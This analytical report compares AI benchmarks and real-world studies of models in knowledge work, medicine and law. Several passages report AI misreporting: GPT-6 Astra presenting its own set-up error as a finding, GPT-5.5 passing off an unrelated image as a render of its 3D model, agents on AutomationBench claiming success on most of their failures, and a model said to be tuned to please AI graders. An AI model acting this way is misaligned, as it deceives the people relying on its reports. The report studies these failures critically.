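Agents' Last Exam, created by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, and more than 300 experts in various fields, consists of long assignments with several steps. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reported in June that many models passed none of the hardest tasks. OpenAI's comparison in November gave partial credit, so its results can't be compared with the June pass rates. It also covered 122 tasks for GPT-6.2 Astra but only 113 for Fable 5.2, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over some of the work. If Fable 5.2 averaged 50% on the 113 tasks, its average on all 122 would be about 46% with no credit for the other nine and about 54% with full credit. Counting the nine tasks could therefore reduce Astra's 5.5-point lead to less than 2 points or increase it to more than 9.

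AA-Briefcase is a test by Artificial Analysis of agents' reasoning on business tasks. Like the Elo ratings in GDPval-AA, its scores measure models only relative to each other. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a 100-point gap between the two models, which on the usual Elo scale means Fable 5.1 should win about 64% of comparisons.

*GDPx*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and cybersecurity. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance example in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. The agent normally has up to eight hours. The score is its average success rate over three attempts, with equal weight for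 each field.

When SemiAnalysis published the benchmark on November 2, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. A model that scores zero in two of the 11 equally weighted fields can't get more than 82% overall, and if its total is 12.0%, it averages 14.7% in the other nine. Each field has only about 19 tasks, so one more success adds about half a point to the total, and gaps of a point or less between models mean very little.

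### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

These benchmarks rely on an imagined or reconstructed version of what a client or boss would want. Epoch AI, which publishes reports and charts on AI progress, avoided that problem by testing models on its own staff's work and judging the results as it would judge a colleague's.

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, made the first attempt in February 2026, and the agents failed at all three tasks. Epoch AI presented the trial as a method others could copy, in which people pick tasks they do regularly, see how well AI does them, and repeat the exercise to measure progress. The judgments are subjective, as many judgments about work are. Ho expected models to be able to do all three tasks before the end of the decade.

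In October, Epoch expanded the idea to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye scored each result against the criteria they would apply to an employee's work (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

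One failure shows why the remaining 35% matters. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models, and it set their answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who knew the set-up might have caught the mistake, but someone who read only the conclusions would have been misled about the models. Fable 5.1's failure in graphic design was more obvious. It had many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed so much into a chart that readers would have struggled to find the point, while a human designer made a simple, clean one.

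Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded the work by hand, and again none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are practically tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. When analyzing a data center, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the findings that mattered most. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a concern if models are to check their own work.

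One reason two models that tie on an index are 17 points apart on real work may be that the index is built from tests with clear instructions and easily graded answers. In October, Epoch's researchers noticed that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble with what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. A model like that would do well on automatically graded benchmarks and lose points when the person who ordered the work reads it. This is one commentator's impression, but it is consistent with the gap between the two models.

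The gap could also be partly due to chance. If the November test had the same 11 tasks as the October one, a 17-point difference in the average is 187 points in total, and a few tasks could account for nearly all of it.

Likewise, no successes in 11 tasks is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that would succeed on 24% of such tasks still has about a 5% chance of failing all 11, if the tasks are independent. So the result doesn't prove that models are worse at Epoch's work than at the Remote Labor Index's projects, where Fable 5 succeeded on nearly 16%. Hong and colleagues had also removed the task of producing a basic chart from the October test, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a benchmark drops each task once models learn to do it, its success rate will stay at zero no matter how much they improve.

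### Why the scores are so far apart

The scoring rule accounts for some of the spread. Fable 5.2 earned 82% of the available credit on the same work where it completed no task to Epoch's standard, so whether it looks nearly ready or far from ready depends on which number one reports. On GDPx, Kan and colleagues grade the finance and legal tasks as all or nothing by default, but they switched to partial credit to learn more about how models differ in those two fields. A score of zero under the default rule means that no model got everything right, though many may have got a good part of it right.

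But differences in scoring can't explain the biggest gap, which must come mainly from the work itself. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use almost the same rule. A model succeeds if a human judge rates its work at least as good as a professional's. GPT-5.5 did this on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks, if that figure includes ties, and on 6% of the index's projects.

The most obvious difference between the work in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is the software it requires. Most GDPval deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can create by writing code. Much of the Remote Labor Index involves 3D models, drawings, video and audio, which professionals produce in graphical programs where they constantly look at the result and adjust it. The Center for AI Safety considers this kind of computer use the weakest skill of today's agents. One project in the index calls for a floor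 plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model without textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture unrelated to the 3D model. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the mismatch.

Computer use is improving quickly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes to reach 65.7%. Fable 5.1 scored 72.9%, nearly the same as GPT-6 Astra, but the two models differ on some other tests of office work, which suggests that using software isn't the whole problem. Fable 5.1 is 100 points ahead on AA-Briefcase, while GPT-6 Astra leads by 41.4% to 31.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflows that span several business applications. Both averaged 65% in Epoch's October test. These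 benchmarks reward somewhat different mixes of skills, so they don't give buyers a consistent answer about which model is better at "knowledge work".

Agents on AutomationBench can also report success when they have failed. A task counts as completed only if the final state of the applications passes every check. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis in which a Claude Opus model reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. These models are older than the ones with the scores above, but any user who relies on an agent's closing message is bound to catch few of its failures.

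The tests also differ in whether a model is given the information it needs or has to find it. Under30CEO reports SemiAnalysis's criticism that every GDPval prompt contains all the necessary detail, which real jobs rarely do. This is slightly exaggerated. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes a GDPval task in which the model, acting as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer, has to look up World Health Organization standards on the web to prepare a quote. Still, finding one public document is much easier than working out which of 2,000 files about a company matter. The best evidence that context makes a difference is an experiment in which GPT-5 did worse after researchers cut hints from GDPval's requests, but GPT-5 is an old model, and the cuts also removed formatting instructions. A better test would give an agent the same GDPx deal twice, once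 with all the files and once with only the relevant ones.

Task length may not explain why scores differ between GDPval, where the median task takes a person four hours, and the Remote Labor Index, where the median is 11.5 hours. Agents that work longer have more chances to go wrong, and in software, where researchers have measured this most carefully, models do fail more often on tasks that take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in its own data by the time a professional needed, the success rate was flat or rose slightly with length. Models still can't do some quick jobs, like transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it, but they can finish in a few minutes some illustrations and programs that would take a person hours. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do it, at least across fields as different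 as these, though it may still be useful within one field.

Safety filters lower some scores without making the model less able. Developers add these filters, also called classifiers, to stop models from helping with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the filters sometimes block legitimate work too. SemiAnalysis publishes a second ranking without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the fields where the filters sometimes intervene. At launch, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best model for cybersecurity but came fourth overall, and Kan and colleagues suspected that Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology because its filters were weaker. They consider both rankings legitimate. A hospital laboratory is left without an answer whether the model was blocked or lacked the ability, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving.

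Unlike other failures, a refusal is obvious to the user. If a model declines to analyze a virus, the user knows to ask someone else, and the harm is usually limited to delay. A fallback model is more dangerous if the user doesn't realize that a different, possibly weaker, model wrote the answer.

A model's score also depends on its settings. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Fable 5.2 at 1753 on GDPval-AA with "xhigh" reasoning effort, 77 points below the same model's rating of 1830 in another configuration. On the Elo scale, the higher-rated configuration should beat the other about 61% of the time. A company that tries the model in its cheaper settings may get noticeably worse work than the headline score suggests.

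Finally, scores differ because benchmark designers choose tasks for different reasons. The GDPval researchers wanted typical work from large occupations and didn't check whether models would fail at it. SemiAnalysis wanted GDPx to distinguish between future models, so it aimed for tasks that today's models rarely solve, in fields where it expects customers to pay for the most capable ones. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call difficulty the most notable thing about the benchmark. They left out government and real estate because they think many tasks there don't justify an expensive model. GDPx's 19.3% is therefore the share a model can do of a set of tasks chosen to be very hard, not an estimate of how much professional work it can do.

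Tasks can also be difficult for bad reasons, such as a missing file, an ambiguous instruction or a wrong answer key. Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis's quality checks flagged nearly half of the tasks in another popular coding benchmark as broken. In October, Epoch AI announced that it had reviewed four benchmarks and found one sound and three flawed, and that it didn't have enough information to judge four more. Low scores on a benchmark that nobody has checked could be due to flaws in the benchmark.

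### Do the high scores or the low ones mislead more?

Epoch's results support the view that parity scores make models look too useful. According to Hong and colleagues, every output in the October test would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it, and someone still has to find and fix every mistake. They suggest that this is why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores. GDPval's review times also support this view. By the earlier calculation, in which a professional reviews each draft and redoes the bad ones, a model with an 84.9% win rate makes the work about 2.4 times as fast, if ties count as usable. Even a model that never lost would make it only 3.7 times as fast, because reviewing takes so long.

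Work that fails Epoch's test can still be useful. A 2.4-fold speedup would be very large in most offices. Epoch itself had a use for basic charts when they were good enough most of the time, and organizations pay for contractor-level analysis of data centers. The employee standard is right for deciding whether to hand over a task completely, but too strict for deciding whether to use a model for a first draft.

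The opposite complaint is that scores on very hard benchmarks stay near zero until models suddenly start passing, and that people mistake the low scores for a lack of progress. This happened with the Remote Labor Index. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reported that the score had "barely moved" by mid-2026 and quoted someone who said it was still below 5% after six months. Very soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety published a score of 15.8%. GDPx scores rose even faster. GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% at the start of November and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% before the end of the month, while Anthropic's Fable went from 8.5% to 16.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Weaker filters probably don't explain OpenAI's gain, because Kan and colleagues found that although the new model's filters were less strict, the model itself refused tasks that the old filters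 would have blocked.

All-or-nothing scoring produces jumps like these. A model that gets most of a project right earns the same zero as one that gets nothing right, so years of improvement can go unrecorded until models meet the last few requirements. Hong and colleagues expect models to reach a passing standard on one task after another, and companies to hand over each task as that happens. If they are right, steadily rising partial credit gives an earlier warning than the pass rate. If Epoch's two rounds of testing are comparable, the best partial score on its tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November.

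However, the low scores aren't just a result of hard questions. The Remote Labor Index consists of ordinary commissions, half of which paid $200 or less, and Fable 5 failed 202 of 240. On the evidence so far, I would trust the benchmarks with strict standards more for judging whether an agent can work without supervision, and GDPval more for judging whether an expert would find its draft worth reading.

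Failures are also becoming harder to describe. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts. GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding about other models is an example of such a gap, because every sentence in the write-up could look reasonable to a reader who didn't know how the experiment was set up.

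## How well do models do in medicine, alone and in use?

Medical researchers have tested models on written questions, on written cases that doctors also solve, in experiments where people consult the model, and in clinics with real patients. Each successive setting comes closer to what matters to a patient but takes longer and costs more to study. So almost all the evidence on the newest models comes from written tests, while the trials with patients used models from 2024 and 2025.

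### Answers graded against physicians' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. For these, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a model's reply meets. These figures come from *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark. OpenAI reports that o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o, which came out 11 months earlier.

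Longer replies may explain some of that gain, because a reply that covers more has more chances to meet a criterion. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the successor, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its scores for length. It has 525 cases in which a clinician asks a professional question and the model writes the next reply, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case. The length adjustment also makes practical sense, since a busy doctor may not read to the end of a long answer.

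A good score on either test means that the replies contain what physicians think they should. These scores help find gaps in a model's knowledge and compare models. But the model writes only the next reply, so it never has to find out over several turns what the other person forgot to mention, and nobody has to understand the reply or act on it. A general score also doesn't show a hospital whether the advice fits local practice. *ClinConsensus* notes, for instance, that HealthBench doesn't cover Chinese guidelines.

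PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also uses, is closer to a doctor's daily work. An agent handles 100 cases from 21 specialties in an electronic health record and has to pass 670 checkpoints. Software checks the state of the record, and rubrics cover the reasoning and the notes.

### Models against doctors on written cases

The New England Journal of Medicine has long published clinicopathological conferences, in which a doctor reasons through a difficult case with a known answer. Researchers have used these cases to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 of them to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The correct diagnosis was first on the model's list in 52% of cases and somewhere on the list in 78.3%. The figure rises to 97.9% if diagnoses that were very close or merely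 helpful also count.

The model could have read some of these cases in training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on cases from after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Published puzzles are tidier than real patient files, so the researchers ran a more realistic test using the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as they stood at three points in the visit. The full version of o1 and two senior doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The blinding worked, as one scorer answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time when asked to guess the source, and the other did so 94.4% of the time. The table gives the share of patients for whom a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

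| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Among 76 patients, the model led the better doctor by nine patients at triage but by only two at admission. Its advantage over the doctors was largest when the least information was available.

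The conditions favored the model in one respect, because the doctors had only the text of the record and couldn't see, question or examine the patient. This is a fair test of a second opinion on paper, which is how Brodeur and colleagues describe it. They also point out that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs treatment now and where to send them, not what the final diagnosis will be. The two doctors compared with o1 were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors as the title of KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) suggests. In that article, Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, doubts that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

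o1-preview had one of its least impressive results on the part of the study most relevant to serious consequences. For a set of teaching cases, the researchers counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared on each list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly better than for GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. Each group had at most 18 responses, so the researchers could have missed a real difference.

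Microsoft's study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested whether a system can also gather the information. It turned 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step encounters. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else, and a "gatekeeper" model reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. The study also counts the cost of visits and tests, so ordering everything is a bad strategy. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. One asks the questions, another orders the tests and a third challenges the others' conclusions.

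In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO was 85.5% accurate and the 21 experienced physicians were 20% accurate. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the doctors had not been allowed to use textbooks or ask colleagues, as any doctor would. In the version that appeared in Science in October 2026, the doctors could use reference materials. They scored 36.1% and MAI-DxO 83.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The lead shrank from about 65 points to 47, probably in part because of the reference materials, although other differences between the two versions may have contributed.

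Even the 36.1% figure does not estimate how often a hospital would solve such cases. The participants were generalists working alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard. The comparison on 325 more typical emergency cases is better evidence about ordinary practice. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%, and its tests cost between a third and a half as much as theirs. But the doctors still had to work through a text interface, and the cases came from patients admitted to a hospital. Neither set of cases can show how a model handles the many people who see a doctor and turn out to have nothing serious.

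Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right, at an estimated cost of $8,400 per case. Adding MAI-DxO raised accuracy by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 per case. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 72% alone and almost 87% with the system. Alone, it was therefore less accurate than GPT-5. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the system.

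### Members of the public with a model

Bean and colleagues' study, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, is the clearest evidence of what happens when a patient uses the model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

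The transcripts allow us to follow the right answer from the model to the user.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the user, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The model gave about a quarter fewer correct answers because of what users told it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the problem, and the model answered only those questions, whereas a doctor would have asked about their other symptoms.

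Users then left about half of the remaining correct answers out of their decisions. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and users wrote down 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Users were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The models made mistakes of their own. Two users described a brain hemorrhage in nearly the same words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

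The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using a model, and a little under half of the control group named one. The groups didn't differ significantly on the more important decision about what to do. Only 43% of all answers to that question were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time.

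The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with a real headache might describe it better or press the model harder, but might also be frightened and do worse, and the study doesn't show which is more likely. The researchers also tried a popular shortcut, replacing the participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the real participants did, and their results in each scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants. A developer who tested a medical chatbot on simulated patients would overestimate how well it works with real people and would not learn which scenarios cause trouble.

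### Doctors with a model

In the trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 hardly helped, although doctors should be better at using a model because they know which symptoms matter and can recognize a bad suggestion. The median score was 76% for doctors who had GPT-4 and 74% for those who didn't, while Brodeur and colleagues report 92% for GPT-4 alone.

In a second trial, by contrast, doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it, and about as well as the model alone. In that trial, 46 physicians with GPT-4 and 46 with the usual reference works decided on treatment and follow-up for five patients. The median score was 41% for doctors with GPT-4, 34% for those without it, and 42% for GPT-4 alone.

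The two trials together suggest that doctors benefit from a model up to a point, but don't follow it when it performs much better than they do. They may be accepting suggestions that fit their own view and discarding the others, though there are too few cases to be sure. Both trials used GPT-4 and written cases based on real patients, so neither can show whether better scores on such cases lead to healthier patients.

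### Models in clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, which runs on an OpenAI model, reads the officer's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri describes an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She says she would have missed this on any other day, and credits the tool with the referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

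Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Devex reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. Because this was a quality improvement study and OpenAI, which makes the model, helped run it, the obvious next step was a randomized trial that measured patient outcomes.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran that trial in 16 of Penda's clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which used GPT-4o, and followed their patients for 14 days. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't.

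The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The adjustment matters because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the results are compatible with a useful effect or none. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% reliably, a trial would need about 21,600 patients, and more once you account for patients of the same officer having similar results, but this one had 9,347.

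The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other, which could matter because only about 100 in each group had a bad outcome. But the tool might help more at a worse-run clinic, since Penda already audits its care, and 14 days is too short for a benefit like an early heart referral to show up. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm.

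The officers' notes did improve. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool (the odds were about 1.7 times as high). If reviewers judge care by the notes, a tool that improves notes will also make the care look better, which could explain some of the fall in errors in the 2025 study.

The trial's researchers also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, which it issues when it classifies something in an officer's notes as wrong or harmful. Experts rated 91.8% of the warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered their decisions unjustified in 71.6%. Subtracting all the fully followed warnings and all those not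 rated safe and appropriate from the unjustified decisions leaves at least 439 cases in which an officer failed, without good reason, to fully follow advice that the experts considered safe and appropriate.

In a study at Beth Israel Deaconess published in October 2026, people with an upcoming urgent appointment first described their problem in writing to AMIE, a Google chatbot, while a doctor watched every conversation. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the doctors didn't have to stop any of the 98 conversations, although they noted one invented statement and clarified medical points in five. With a sample this small, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. Libnanews' *AMIE* adds that the patient's final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 56% of cases and among the top seven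 in 90%. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the study can't show what would have happened without a doctor watching.

Utah has begun to reduce physician review of an AI prescribing app in stages. Since October 5, 2026, the app, from the startup Nolla Health, has prescribed acne treatments to adults based on photographs and a questionnaire. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the app sends out prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

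The state chose a task in which mistakes do little harm. The app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists further restrictions, among them that the app can't treat severe acne or pregnant patients and that harmful effects must be reported within 24 hours. In the formula for expected harm, low harm per error can make up for a low catch rate, and the catch rate will be low. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five of them are harmful. A physician who checked a random 10% would miss all five in 59% of such months, even if the physician recognized every harmful prescription in the sample. Most harmful prescriptions would then have to be found through patients' own reports.

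The first stages can't show much about rare mistakes either. If physicians find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be 3%, and if they find none in 500, it could still be 0.6%. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla claims more than 96% agreement with doctors in its own tests. But a disagreement may be about which of two similar creams to use or about a patient who shouldn't have had either, and only the second kind matters for safety.

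The pilot also has no comparison group. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, the director of the state's AI office, says the company will send monthly reports with patient numbers and any outcomes it has observed. These may reveal a serious problem, but they can't show whether patients do better than they would with a dermatologist or, for the many who can't afford the $150 to $300 for a visit, without one. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, argues that an AI that practices medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as a human, and doubts that it can.

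### Would newer models close the gap between model and user?

A natural reply to the disappointing results is that the models were old. That is certainly true of the trials with people.

| Study | Model | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials of doctors on written cases | GPT-4 | Doctors |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (August to October 2024) | Members of the public |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2025 release) | Clinical officers with real patients |
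| AMIE study | Google's AMIE (April to November 2025) | Real patients, with a doctor watching |
| Brodeur and colleagues | o1-preview and o1 | Nobody (model alone) |
| MAI-DxO study | Several, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | Nobody (model alone) |

Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. In their study, a model mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but users included one in their final answer about half as often. If a new model always mentioned a relevant condition, but users remained as bad at choosing among its suggestions, about 50% of users would answer correctly, roughly the same as people who had no model.

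To do much better than a web search, a model would also have to make its suggestions easier to act on, which newer models could plausibly do. If most of the conditions a model listed were correct, instead of a third, users' bad choices among them would matter less. A model would also help more if it put the most urgent possibility first and explained why, instead of mentioning two or three in passing. AMIE's results suggest that a system built for the purpose can get enough information from real patients. It is not known whether those patients would have drawn the right conclusion by themselves, because all of them went on to see a doctor.

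Better models might also widen the gap between how models do alone and how they do in use. On the five treatment cases where doctors with GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone, o1-preview scored 89%. The doctors weren't given o1-preview, but if they had used it the way the diagnosis trial's participants used GPT-4, most of the improvement would have been lost. The Kenyan trial suggests the same. More than nine in ten serious warnings were already appropriate, so a more accurate model could improve fewer than one in ten. But in at least 44% of serious warnings, the officer had no good reason for not fully following sound advice. Officers might still come to trust a better tool more over time, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes, which left little time to weigh a warning.

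None of this shows that current models would fail when the public uses them. The strongest argument for a new trial is that the old one cost so little. Its 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

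## How well do models do in law, finance and business decisions?

Doctors usually learn eventually what was wrong with a patient, so researchers can check a model's answer against that, but lawyers, tax advisers and managers often don't find out whether they were right. A company that expands into Italy never finds out what it would have earned by staying in Germany, and a badly drafted clause may do no harm for ten years.

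Experts also disagree about which answers are best. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experts ranked models' answers to the same business questions. Their rankings correlated weakly (a Kendall's tau of 0.34), which means that two experts put any two answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In legal work, the facts are often spread over many documents. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe a task from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for law firms. In a fictional $458 million takeover, the agent has to find the contracts that a change of ownership would affect and assess the risk to the deal. The files contain eight important contracts and other documents that may be irrelevant. The grading rubric has 57 criteria about nine legal problems planted in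 the files. One criterion is whether the report reconciles the contracts' different definitions of "change of control". An agent can notice these differences only by comparing the contracts.

Harvey counts a task as passed only if the work meets every criterion because, as Grupen and colleagues argue, a single missed risk could change the terms of a deal or come to light after closing.

### Legal work from a client's files

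Harvey's public benchmark has about 1,250 tasks with about 60 criteria each. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, LAB-AA, on a private set of 120 tasks, five from each of 24 practice areas. Three AI judges check every criterion, and the score for a task is the share of judges that find the work meets all the criteria.

The current version, v1.1, also checks for hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up. If a document contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, the task scores zero. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* explains that Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a main factor in which drafts the professionals preferred.

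Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) covers Harvey's private tasks without the hallucination rule, so the table includes its results too.

| Model | LAB-AA score | Criteria met (LAB-AA) | Material hallucinations per task | Full passes at Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | 16.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | 23.3% |
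| Qwen4 Max | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 | 21.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | 5.0% |

The best model, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI configured for lawyers, meets more than 94% of the criteria but fully passes only 20.8% of the tasks. If the private tasks have as many criteria as the public ones, its average draft misses three or four criteria. With 120 tasks, the margin of error on its pass rate is about 7 points either way, so its lead over the general model may be due to chance.

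Astra for Law failed 79% of the tasks but averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so no more than about 3% of its drafts can have contained one. Nearly all of its failed drafts must therefore have failed because they lacked something the rubric required or got it wrong, not because of the hallucination rule. Muse Spark 1.3 meets the most criteria of any model in the table but averages more than one material false statement per task. A model that writes down everything it finds may cover more of the rubric and also make more mistakes, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether this explains Muse Spark's results.

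Muse Wonder Full and Qwen4 Max score 10 to 12 points higher at Vals AI, which scores without the rule, while GPT-6.2 Astra gains only about a point. The larger gains are what one would expect if the rule made those two models fail many tasks. But Vals AI also used different judges and a different scaffold, and it warns against comparing the two sets of results. Fable 5.2 scores lower without the rule, so the other differences clearly affect the scores. Some of the tasks' criteria were also faulty, and Harvey removed 17 unsolvable ones from the private set before this version.

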